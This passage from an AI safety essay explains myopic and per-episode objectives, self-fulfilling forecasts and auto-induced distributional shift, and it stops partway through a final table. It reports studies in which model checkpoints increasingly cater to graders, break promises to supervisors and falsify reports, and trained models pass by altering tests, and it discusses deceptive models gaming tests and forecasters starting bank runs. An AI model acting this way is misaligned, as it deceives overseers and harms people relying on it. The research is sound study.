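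But a span of time doesn't show how many actions are working towards the same reward. Suppose the ten copies work at the same time and finish within an hour. The incentivized episode lasts an hour whether they share one reward or get ten separate ones, but they have a reason to help each other only if they share the reward. Redwood's definition captures this difference. Carlsmith's is better suited to the tutor, where the model takes no further action during the month but its effects continue. A developer who wants to know what a per-episode agent might attempt needs to know both which actions work towards the same reward and how long it takes for that reward to be settled.

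### The whole episode or a single action

Reward sharing can be one-sided. Suppose the developers in the coding example forget to separate the two rewards, and training uses the ordinary return, which credits each action with every later reward. The coding actions then get credit for both the code and the review, while the review actions get credit only for the review.

The ordinary return can reward planting mistakes in code. Suppose the review earns 1 for each real mistake it finds, and planting an obvious mistake lowers the code's reward by 0.5. With separate rewards, planting a mistake that the review finds lowers the coding actions' return by 0.5. With the ordinary return, which also includes the review's reward, it raises their return by 0.5. The credit each action gets is well defined in both cases, even though it is unclear whether the actions all belong to one episode.

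Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of agent. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* chooses actions that lead to high reward on the current episode. A *return-on-the-action seeker* chooses each action only for the return on that action. At step t, this return is Gₜ, the discounted sum of the rewards from that step onward.

The first agent chooses all the actions in an episode to serve a single goal. The second chooses each action to serve that action's own goal, so its actions are like the separate parties in Demski's account of Pareto improvements.

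The two agents behave identically when the only reward is undiscounted and comes at the end of the episode. In a four-step episode with γ = 1 and a reward of R after the last step, G₁, G₂, G₃ and G₄ all equal R. Anything that raises the return on one action therefore raises the return on every action, and the episode's reward, by the same amount. Language models are commonly trained with one reward at the end, so training would not favour one kind of agent over the other. Either could emerge, and the training scores would be the same.

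With discounting, an agent that maximizes total reward on the episode and one that maximizes the return on each action can choose different plans. Suppose one plan yields a reward of 1 at step 4 and a slower plan yields 1.1 at step 6. The first agent takes the slower plan because its total reward is higher. With γ at 0.9, the return on the first action is 0.9³ = 0.729 for the quick plan and 0.9⁵ × 1.1, or about 0.65, for the slow one, so the second agent takes the quick plan. If both plans finished at the same step, discounting would shrink both returns by the same factor, and both agents would choose the same plan. With γ at 0, the second agent is absolutely myopic.

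If γ is 1, having several rewards in an episode does not by itself make the agents behave differently. The natural reading of "the reward on an episode" is then the sum of those rewards, though Redwood considers it ill-defined in this case. At step 3, the return leaves out the rewards from steps 1 and 2, but the agent can no longer change those, so the plan with the highest return also gives the highest total. The exception is when the agent can still change past rewards. If it finds at step 3 that it can edit the stored reward for step 1, raising that reward increases the episode's total but not the return on the current action. As with BoMAI's memory cell, what the agent does then depends on which quantity it takes its reward to be.

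The agents also behave differently when training scores different actions by different standards. Developers may do this on purpose, by adding a separate approval score to each action, or by accident. For example, many training methods clip the credit for an action, capping how strongly any one action can change the model. Redwood notes that this can leave the actions in an episode with slightly conflicting incentives. An agent that follows each action's own credit will then score better than one that maximizes reward over the whole episode.

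### Episodic and myopic

Demski's first post on partial agency conflated episodic tasks with short-sighted systems, which he later distinguished in "Defining Myopia". A task is *episodic* if it breaks into independent stretches, and a system in such a task will look short-sighted whether or not its goal is short-sighted. But a system can also be short-sighted in a task without episodes, as Demski's sequence predictor is.

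A reader suggested to Demski that short-sightedness arises because learning algorithms usually assume that each example is an independent sample, so they cannot represent the possibility that one answer will influence the next question. Demski at first accepted this explanation, then rejected it because he could make the same argument about *Solomonoff induction*, which does not assume independence. Solomonoff induction is an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence and gives more weight to those that have predicted it well.

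Suppose the leading hypothesis deliberately makes a bad prediction now because this will make later data easier to predict. A rival with very little weight can predict accurately now and also benefit from the easier data later. The method scores hypotheses only on how well they predicted, regardless of which one had the most influence at the time. The rival therefore gains weight relative to the leading hypothesis, until the latter has too little influence to manipulate the data. This doesn't require the examples to be independent.

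Episodes limit both the past and the future that matter, so it is easy to confuse forgetting earlier episodes with ignoring later ones. BoMAI learns its world model from all its past episodes but aims to maximize reward only in the current one. Its episodes also aren't independent, because the operator carries memories in and out of the room. BoMAI is therefore myopic even though its task is not episodic in Demski's sense.

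The opposite combination is an agent with no memory that plans far ahead. Demski finds it more exotic, but a chess program that sees only the current board and searches thirty moves deep is a near example. Wiping a system's memory after each conversation therefore does not give it a per-episode objective. If its goal extends to later conversations, it could write notes for its successors or try to influence the people who will start those conversations.

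### Do current models seek reward?

BoMAI pursues reward because its designers defined it to. Gradient descent doesn't specify a goal this way, so experiments are needed to tell whether trained models pursue reward at all. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

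They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs in training, though they also use the term for graders in tests and monitors in ordinary use. Ordinary observation will not reveal this dependence, because a model that pursues high scores and a model that does what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling the model what the grader rewards doesn't work well either, because the model may disbelieve the claim, or recognize that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

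So they trained the model further to change its beliefs. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that described a world in which the belief was true. The documents described what the grader and others preferred, but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences.

Early attempts that changed only one belief at a time failed. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might conclude that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a style and that users prefer its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measurement is the rate of the style in the first copy minus its rate in the second. If the model sides with the grader, the difference is positive. (For averages across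 several styles they use log-odds, so that a style which is already very common or very rare can still register a change.)

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it still did so for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned that way.

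They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear on short tasks and weaker or mixed on some of the others, including realistic programming exercises.

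The most striking result concerns honesty. In one task the model needs administrator rights to use an editing tool, and it can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. Højmark and colleagues recorded how often it made the promise and then broke it to finish the job:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
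|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first column, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the second column, it believed that leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed the grader wanted.

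Training that rewards cheating had a comparable effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, which they learned to pass by altering the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the learned cheating, which suggests that the training had strengthened a general tendency to cater to the grader as well as specific ways of cheating.

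The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints are not the model the public used. Most of the tasks were short, and the extra training might have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a low result on a new model could mean that the documents had failed to instill the beliefs. But newer systems show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

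These measurements support the claim that some models pursue reward, but they do not show that the pursuit stops at the end of an episode. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A deceptively aligned model with long-term plans would therefore side with the grader in these tests, just as a per-episode agent would. The tests also do not distinguish models that seek reward on the episode from models that seek return on the action. To measure how far ahead a model's pursuit of reward extends, an experimenter would have to hold the grader's preferences fixed and vary the model's beliefs about the later effects of a good score, for example whether it affects which model the developers keep.

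## Caring only about the current output

An agent that cares only about its current reward can still have a reason to change the world, because that reward may depend on what happens after the agent acts. The simplest case is a system that answers questions about the future. People act on its answers, and their actions can change the events it was asked about. Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a post in the series *Partial Agency*, is about such a predictor.

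### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the probability that a new restaurant will survive its first year. If the paper prints 0.9, lenders and customers gain confidence, and the restaurant's chance of surviving is 0.9. If it prints 0.5, they hold back, and the chance is 0.5. Either number is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, meaning that publishing it helps make it true.

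The developers score the system by squared error. Survival counts as 1 and closure as 0, and the loss is the square of the gap between that number and the forecast. If the system announces p and the true probability is then q, its average loss is

expected squared error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how inaccurate the announcement is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and a forecaster can lower it only by changing the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace manipulation by forecasters to this second term. Both of the newspaper's possible announcements are accurate, so the first term is 0 and the expected loss is just the second term, which is 0.25 for announcing 0.5 and 0.09 for announcing 0.9.

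A predictor that optimizes through its influence outputs 0.9, because doing so makes the event easier to predict. A predictor that takes the world as given could settle on either number, since events turn out as often as predicted at both. The first predictor favors the restaurant's survival only because survival is the easier event to predict. If 0.1 were also self-fulfilling, it would have the same expected loss of 0.09, and the first predictor would have no reason to favor survival over failure.

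Both of these predictors optimize only for the current score, so both have a gamma of 0 and the same weights fₙ(i). The definition of absolute myopia therefore doesn't distinguish them. They differ in which methods they use to get a good score.

### Objectives over states, experiences and outputs

Hubinger had this gap in mind when he told Demski that even absolute myopia was too weak for his purposes. He distinguished three things that an agent's objective could be about: the state of the world, the agent's own subjective experience, or the agent's output. (He didn't claim that the list was complete.)

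Hubinger worried that an objective over world states too easily leads an agent to pursue its goal by every available means. An agent with an objective over experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having the experience it wants. Hubinger wanted a third kind, an *output-only objective*, which scores only the answer, not its effects. He thought that an agent that never considers how its output will affect the world might be safe.

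Another commenter pointed out that "output" must be defined carefully. An answer is also a physical thing, a pattern of charges in a memory chip. An agent that wants the chip to hold a certain pattern has a goal about the state of the world, and it could pursue that goal by guarding the chip. The output has to be the value that the agent's code defines, just as a mathematical function defines a value for each input. Nothing that happens to the chip can change that value. The commenter compared this to Newcomb's problem. Someone might want to be a person who takes only one box because such people get the million dollars. An agent with an output-only objective is like someone who wants to be that kind of person for its own sake and has no interest in the money.

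Training could easily produce the physical version instead. Wei Dai, commenting on the opening post of *Partial Agency*, described a system that tries to minimize the number a memory location stores as its loss, a goal like the one that worried BoMAI's designers. Once it understood its own computer, it might overwrite that number by outputting a string that exploits a flaw in the software handling its answers. It would do this even though it considers only the current question. Demski accepted the point and concluded that myopia may be a weaker condition than the one he wanted.

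Commenters disagree about whether such a goal is likely. One argued that training favours simple goals, and that caring about a memory location requires a detailed model of the computer, much as caring about the spread of one's DNA requires a detailed model of biology. Another replied that, with varied enough data and enough training, a goal about the memory location would score better than the simple ones. A third thought a correct goal might drift. A system that starts out wanting accurate answers could notice that a certain memory location always agrees with its idea of accuracy, and come to treat the location as the goal. None of them cited an experiment.

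### Rewriting a goal about the world as a goal about outputs

Demski's more basic objection was that any goal over world states can be turned into a goal over outputs. Suppose an agent wants the restaurant to survive and believes that announcing 0.9 gives it a 0.9 chance of surviving and announcing 0.5 gives it a 0.5 chance. A table that awards 0.9 points to the output "0.9" and 0.5 points to the output "0.5" ranks the outputs exactly as the agent's goal does, without mentioning restaurants. The same method works for any goal, because the table can give each output the expected value that the goal assigns to it. Demski supposed that Hubinger must mean only sufficiently simple functions of the output.

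Hubinger replied that he meant a function that doesn't depend on the output's consequences. He said he had nearly written "simple", but that simplicity was the wrong measure.

This test is incomplete because it depends on how someone arrived at the scores in the table, which an examiner cannot tell from the ranking alone. To find out, the examiner can hold the outputs constant, change what the agent believes they will cause, and see whether the ranking changes. Suppose the agent learns that nobody believes the newspaper any more. An agent that works out its scores from consequences will now score the two announcements equally, while an agent with a fixed table will still prefer 0.9.

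This definition works well for some tasks. If a developer grades a translation against a reference that a human wrote last year, the system's beliefs about what readers will do with the translation shouldn't affect which translation it prefers. The definition works badly for forecasts. An honest forecaster who learns that nobody reads the newspaper *should* change the forecast, because the restaurant's prospects have changed. For a predictor, "does not go through the consequences" has to mean that the predictor doesn't choose its answer for the sake of the consequences, although the answer can still take them into account.

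### Two channels

That distinction can be written down. Let f(p) be the true probability after the predictor announces p, so that q = f(p). The announcement then affects the expected loss through two channels: directly, by being nearer to or further from q, and through the world's reaction, by moving q. In calculus, the rate at which the expected squared error changes with p is

2(p − q) + (1 − 2p) × f′(p)

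where f′(p) is how far the true probability moves for each unit of change in the announcement. The first term is the direct channel, and the second is the world's reaction. A predictor that optimizes through its influence follows the whole sum. Placing a stop-gradient on q deletes the second term. The predictor still sees q move when its announcement moves, but it never picks an announcement in order to move q. The first term is 0 exactly when p = q, so this predictor can come to rest only at a *fixed point*, an announcement that makes itself true.

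For example, an event could have a true probability of f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7), which moves a quarter as much as the announcement p and has its only fixed point at 0.7. At 0.7 the direct term is 0, so the stop-gradient predictor stays there. The reaction term is −0.4 × 0.25 = −0.1, so the other predictor can lower its loss by announcing a higher probability. At 0.8 the true probability is 0.725, and the direct and reaction terms, 0.15 and −0.15, cancel. That predictor therefore announces 0.8, which is inaccurate but gives it a lower loss than the accurate announcement of 0.7.

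A third predictor might not model how publishing its prediction affects the event. If the event would have a probability of 0.6 with no prediction published, the predictor outputs 0.6.

| Predictor | Announces | True probability then | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its influence | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Aware, takes the world as given | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Aware, optimizes through its influence | 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.205 |

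Hubinger's criterion does give a test that someone could run here, because the three kinds of predictor give different answers. The examiner has to know how the world reacts, and the system has to believe the same thing. This is as hard to arrange as the beliefs about graders were in Højmark and colleagues' work. The question should also have a single fixed point. Otherwise, a system that announces 0.9 for the restaurant may have chosen it for the better score or simply ended up there. And a deceptively aligned predictor that recognizes the test can announce 0.7. Training procedures are easier to check, since anyone with the code can see which terms the updates follow.

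### Partial agency

Demski calls optimizing through some channels of influence while ignoring others *partial agency*. His main example is ordinary belief, which adjusts to fit the world rather than changing the world to fit it. Another is respecting an off switch, because the agent could use the switch to further its goals but leaves it alone.

Game theory has the same structure. A player's strategy affects their payoff directly, through their own moves, and indirectly, through other players who know the strategy and respond to it. In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the best strategy while treating the others' strategies as fixed, which ignores the indirect effect. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a reputation for never swerving benefits from the indirect effect, because opponents who know the reputation have a reason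 to swerve.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, formalize this parallel in a theorem. In their *oracle game*, one player, the forecaster, picks p to score well against q, and the other picks q to match f(p). The players could be the forecasting and belief-updating parts of one system. If they choose simultaneously, the equilibria are exactly the fixed points. If the forecaster chooses first and knows how the other will respond, it announces the prediction with the best achievable score, which is 0.8 in the table above.

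Demski found partial agency puzzling, because an agent that used every channel would apparently do better and should outcompete the others. His tentative answer was that learning processes reward partial agency by default, without anyone having to add carefully balanced incentives to a full optimizer. One commenter doubted that the idea was useful, arguing that nobody wants accurate beliefs for their own sake, so the distinction that matters is between means and ends. The commenter added that a capable system maximizing something in the world will work out that it should use the channels it has been neglecting. Demski answered that even if accuracy is only a means, one still has to explain why beliefs are adjusted to fit the world and not the reverse. Both points can hold, since a predictor's goal can differ from what its training rewards.

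### What scoring rules can and cannot do

Another hope is to find a better scoring rule. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which a forecaster expects to score best by reporting its true beliefs. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both proper. This guarantee assumes that the report cannot affect the event being predicted. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a model in which it can. The paper shows that proper rules can then reward manipulation, and it constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in that model.

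Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this difficulty arises for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes). For each such rule, there are worlds with a single fixed point where a different report scores better, even when changing the forecast shifts the true probabilities by a smaller amount. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome probability 0.

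The more influence the forecaster has, the more dishonest the best report can be. With two outcomes and squared error, the gap between the announcement and the truth is at most the largest slope of f times the announcement's distance from 0.5. In the example above, that limit is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, exactly the gap between the announced 0.8 and the true 0.725. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear worlds with five outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast was, on average, a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point. These are toy worlds, but the errors are large enough to mislead anyone relying on the forecast.

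For two outcomes, a designer who can bound the forecaster's influence can choose a rule that makes the best report as close to the truth as desired. However, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has very uneven stakes. They give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, no such rule exists, and the smallest error that a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

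Honest reports would not settle the matter either, because a forecaster who maximizes a score still has preferences between fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. The true probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss of 0.09, and the score gives no reason to prefer the bank's survival. The best announcement of all is not even a fixed point. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the formula gives a true probability of 0.946 and an expected loss of 0.054, lower than for any other forecast. Here a predictor with no interest in money, power or the future would do best by starting a bank run.

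### How the training method decides

Whether training pushes a predictor in this direction depends on details unrelated to its discount factor. In ordinary supervised training, the predictor outputs a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and the algorithm adjusts the predictor toward a nearby probability that would have scored better on that outcome. The update doesn't account for how a different prediction might have changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, on average, these updates follow only the direct channel, so they are stop-gradient updates even though no one designed them to be.

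Other methods use both channels. Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, tries various announcements and reinforces the ones followed by high scores, so an announcement gets credit for its full effect on the score, including any effect it has by changing the event. A method that learns to estimate the score of each possible announcement and picks the highest also counts that effect. Developers can also undo a stop-gradient by accident if they try many learning algorithms and keep the one with the best total score, because this tends to select an algorithm that steers events.

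All of these methods can score a single forecast without giving it credit for later ones. A developer could truthfully call each of them myopic training, but some would still reward the bank run.

The training method also leaves open what the predictor learns. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider a system trained only on historical data. Its predictions could not have changed those events, so training did not reward it for learning to steer them. It may learn a good model of the world and learn to match its forecasts to that model. If it is then asked about something its forecast can affect, and it models that influence correctly, it has to find a forecast that is accurate after the forecast has had its effect. This reasoning is plausible, but it concerns what training rewards, and the system might still generalize differently.

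### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same distinction through *performative prediction*, a framework that Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. It covers any model whose use changes the data it has to predict, such as a traffic forecast that leads drivers to change routes. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. For probability forecasts scored with a strictly proper rule, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. In the earlier table, 0.7 is stable and 0.8 is optimal.

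The two fields rank stability and optimality differently. Performative prediction usually aims for low error, so it favors optimality. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, sorts algorithms by which of the two they seek. Repeated retraining seeks stability, while other methods estimate how the data will shift and account for that shift when optimizing. The review warns that retraining may settle on a stable point that is suboptimal and possibly unfair. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stability because the optimal forecaster misreports its beliefs and chooses among possible futures.

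Stability has its own problems. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there may be several stable points, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case where the optimal prediction is 1/2 but no prediction is stable. This can happen when the world's reaction to a forecast changes abruptly, as it often does when people act once a forecast crosses a threshold. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds 1/2. If distancing always works, a high forecast leads to few infections and a low one leads to many, so no single forecast is right.

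Economists have worried about this since at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because they can defeat themselves. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can nevertheless always efficiently find a predictor whose forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and across any chosen collection of checks. The predictor may randomize its forecasts, so the result holds even when outcomes change abruptly in response to forecasts. But such a predictor can have the highest error of any available and explain none of the variation in outcomes. The restaurant forecast of 0.5 illustrates this. It is perfectly accurate, but no accurate forecast of a yes-or-no event has a higher expected squared error.

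Boeken and colleagues offer two ways of changing how the forecaster is scored. One is to score only the inaccuracy, (p − q)², and drop the term for unpredictability. Both restaurant forecasts then have a loss of 0, so even a predictor that uses its influence on the outcome to lower its loss has no reason to prefer either. The scorer doesn't know q, so it has to estimate the loss from at least two outcomes under the same forecast. That is feasible for thousands of similar patients but not for one bank.

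The other approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. In the epidemic example, "few infections with distancing, many without" is correct whatever officials do. But the forecaster can still get a better score by lying about the option that isn't chosen. Suppose a decision-maker wants an event to happen and will choose whichever of two options has the higher forecast. The event has a probability of 0.5 under option A and 0.25 under option B. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 0.2 for A leads the decision-maker to choose B, where the honest forecast of 0.25 has a lower expected squared error of about 0.19. Because A is never tried, the false forecast is never tested. Boeken and colleagues show that including the decision-maker's payoff in the forecaster's reward can fix the incentives, but this gives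 the forecaster a stake in the result, which an output-only objective was supposed to avoid.

Taking the world as given is therefore safer than optimizing through one's influence, but it does not make a predictor harmless. Hubinger accepted that the predictor he wanted could still make self-fulfilling predictions, and said he wasn't very concerned so long as nothing adversarial selected among them. Treutlein and Hudson think the safest predictors would forecast only what they cannot influence. Where influence is unavoidable, they prefer a stop-gradient, because the forecasts are honest and the predictor doesn't choose a fixed point to suit a goal. The fixed point then depends on something else, such as the predictor's first forecast. Suppose the newspaper forecasts runs on a series of similar banks, and each time prints the true frequency of runs under its previous forecast. If it starts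 at 0.5, its next forecast is 0.476 and later ones fall towards 0.1, but if it starts at 0.7, its next is 0.718 and later ones climb to 0.9. Nine in ten banks then suffer runs, although no part of the system was trying to cause them.

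## Indifference to one's effect on future inputs

A forecaster that starts a bank run improves its score on the question it is answering. A system can also do better on later questions by changing what those questions will be. Suppose a news site's recommender predicts which articles each visitor will click, and its developers score it on accuracy. The recommender can become more accurate by learning more about the visitors. Its accuracy can also improve if the visitors change, because some people's clicks are easier to predict than others'.

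*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. On the news site, inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which changes who visits (*covariate shift*). A fake story may also make readers more likely to believe similar stories, which changes what the same people click (*concept shift*).

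Such a shift can be good or bad. A collision alarm that works well leads drivers to avoid crashes, so its later data contain fewer of them. A hospital model may predict a low risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma because doctors have been treating them more aggressively. If doctors rely on the model and treat these patients less aggressively, the prediction becomes false and the patients suffer. Neither system causes the shift in order to score better, but Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a learner would.

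### When an incentive is hidden

In their terminology, an incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

On the news site, an incentive to drive some readers away exists whenever other readers are easier to predict. The incentive may be hidden from an algorithm that gives a recommendation no credit for its effect on later visitors. Even if the incentive is revealed, the algorithm may not pursue it, for instance because it is too hard to learn which articles drive people away.

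"Hidden" means hidden from the learner. The engineers may know about the incentive, just as they know that a model could score higher by fitting the test questions, which they keep out of its training. Other researchers use causal diagrams to determine which incentives are present, whereas Krueger and colleagues ask which ones a given learning algorithm would act on. The answer can change when engineers change the algorithm, even if they keep the same scoring method.

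In a realistic setting, a learner that ignores an incentive may have failed to find it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should find any incentive revealed to it. In each, the learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it passes if it does not make that trade.

### Why gradient training should hide it

Demski had already argued in *Partial Agency* that ordinary training gives a network little incentive to manipulate its data. Suppose a slightly worse answer to question 1 would make question 2 much easier. After question 1, gradient descent weakens whatever produced the worse answer. After question 2, it strengthens whatever produced the good answer to question 2, but not the part of the network that made question 2 easy by giving the worse answer to question 1.

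The same part of the network might do both jobs. Demski thinks this would be fragile, because other parts that can answer the easier question share the credit without having lost anything on question 1. If manipulation loses 1 unit on question 1 and gains 5 on question 2, but ten parts share the gain equally, the manipulating part gets back only 0.5. Meanwhile, training strengthens parts that answer question 1 properly.

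Reinforcement learning lacks this protection when γ is above 0, because it credits actions with later rewards. When γ is 0, Demski's argument should apply to reinforcement learning too.

Demski called his intuitions very rough and asked whether anyone could formalize the argument. He also said the argument might fail if the network contained an *inner optimizer*, a part that searches for ways to reach a goal. All the credit could then flow through this part, since few others would have the information needed to exploit what it had set up. Such an optimizer could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term goals.

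Hubinger replied that far-sighted algorithms may be simpler than short-sighted ones, so training might favour them. Demski agreed that this could make manipulators common in practice, but expected them to lose eventually if training penalized manipulation.

### A prediction test

In the first unit test, a learner predicts two numbers at every step, with no input. The first number depends on a hidden state. In one state it has mean 0 and variance σ², and in the other it is always 0. The second number always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for both numbers in either state.

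However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by σ² at the next step. This prediction is therefore better whenever σ² is above 0.25, provided that the next step's error counts.

Gradient descent doesn't account for a prediction's effect on future inputs. By the time the learner makes its current predictions, its previous prediction has already fixed the state. The second prediction affects the current loss only through its own error, and each update on average moves it back towards 0. Krueger and colleagues found that plain gradient learners almost never failed this test or the next one.

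### Playing against one's past self

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

The structure matches that of Xu and Hubinger's button, with smaller stakes. Defecting always raises the reward by 1/2 at the current step and lowers it by 1 at the next, so agents with a γ below 0.5 should defect. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 at every step, while one that always defects gets −1/2 from the second step on. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, and an agent passes by defecting.

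The plain learner's policy is one adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting, trained with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method. Defecting raises the immediate reward by the same amount in both rows of the table, so the updates push the learner towards defection at every step, and it passes.

A policy consisting of one number has no goals and does no reasoning. The test measures what a training procedure favours. A failure shows that a procedure can favour patient behaviour even with γ set to 0.

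### What selection adds

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. It trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks them by performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%, and randomly adjusts the settings. The gradient updates form an inner loop, and the selection among learners forms an outer loop. The outer loop copies a learner's parameters as well as its settings, so it can directly spread a policy that shifts its own data.

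With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests when the population was large and the interval short. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and plotted the levels of far-sighted behaviour instead of giving a single failure rate. They explain that a large population is more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner, and that short intervals give selection more chances to copy it.

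The failures occur because the two loops make different comparisons. The inner loop compares cooperating with defecting when the previous action is fixed, and defecting earns 1/2 more. The outer loop compares learners whose rewards reflect their own previous actions. A learner that keeps cooperating earns 0 and one that keeps defecting earns −1/2, so selection copies the cooperator.

This happens even though selection depends only on the reward at the last step of each interval. Krueger and colleagues found cooperation even with an interval of a single step, when the outer loop's time horizon is no longer than the inner loop's. They give an example with five learners that all cooperate and do no gradient learning. If one starts to defect, it earns 1/2, and selection copies it over a second learner. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while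 the original defector earns −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so selection starts to replace defectors with cooperators.

Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms for these failures and tested each in a separate experiment. One is that the outer loop may optimize over a longer period. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the summed reward of the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

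The other mechanism is a correlation between an agent's current action and its previous one. The test used *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, with γ set to 0 and no outer loop. The agent couldn't observe its previous action, so it kept a single average reward for each action. If cooperation and defection were equally likely at the previous step, those averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. Cooperation can then have the higher estimate, although it never improves the current reward.

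Ten of 30 Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time, and their average rewards for cooperating and for defecting both stayed near −0.07. When such an agent cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise its average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly, earns −1/2 for each defection after the first, and goes back to cooperating. The pattern persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

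Krueger and colleagues saw these failures after setting the previous action to "cooperate" and giving each agent an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. The result shows that Q-learning with a gamma of 0 can fail the test, but the one-in-three failure rate is not an estimate of how often it would fail in ordinary use.

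### Moving the learners around

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place. Since population-based training ranks learners against each other, helping a rival makes the cooperator less likely to survive.

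| Training in the prisoner's dilemma, all with γ = 0 | Without context swapping | With context swapping |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | Almost always defects | Not needed |
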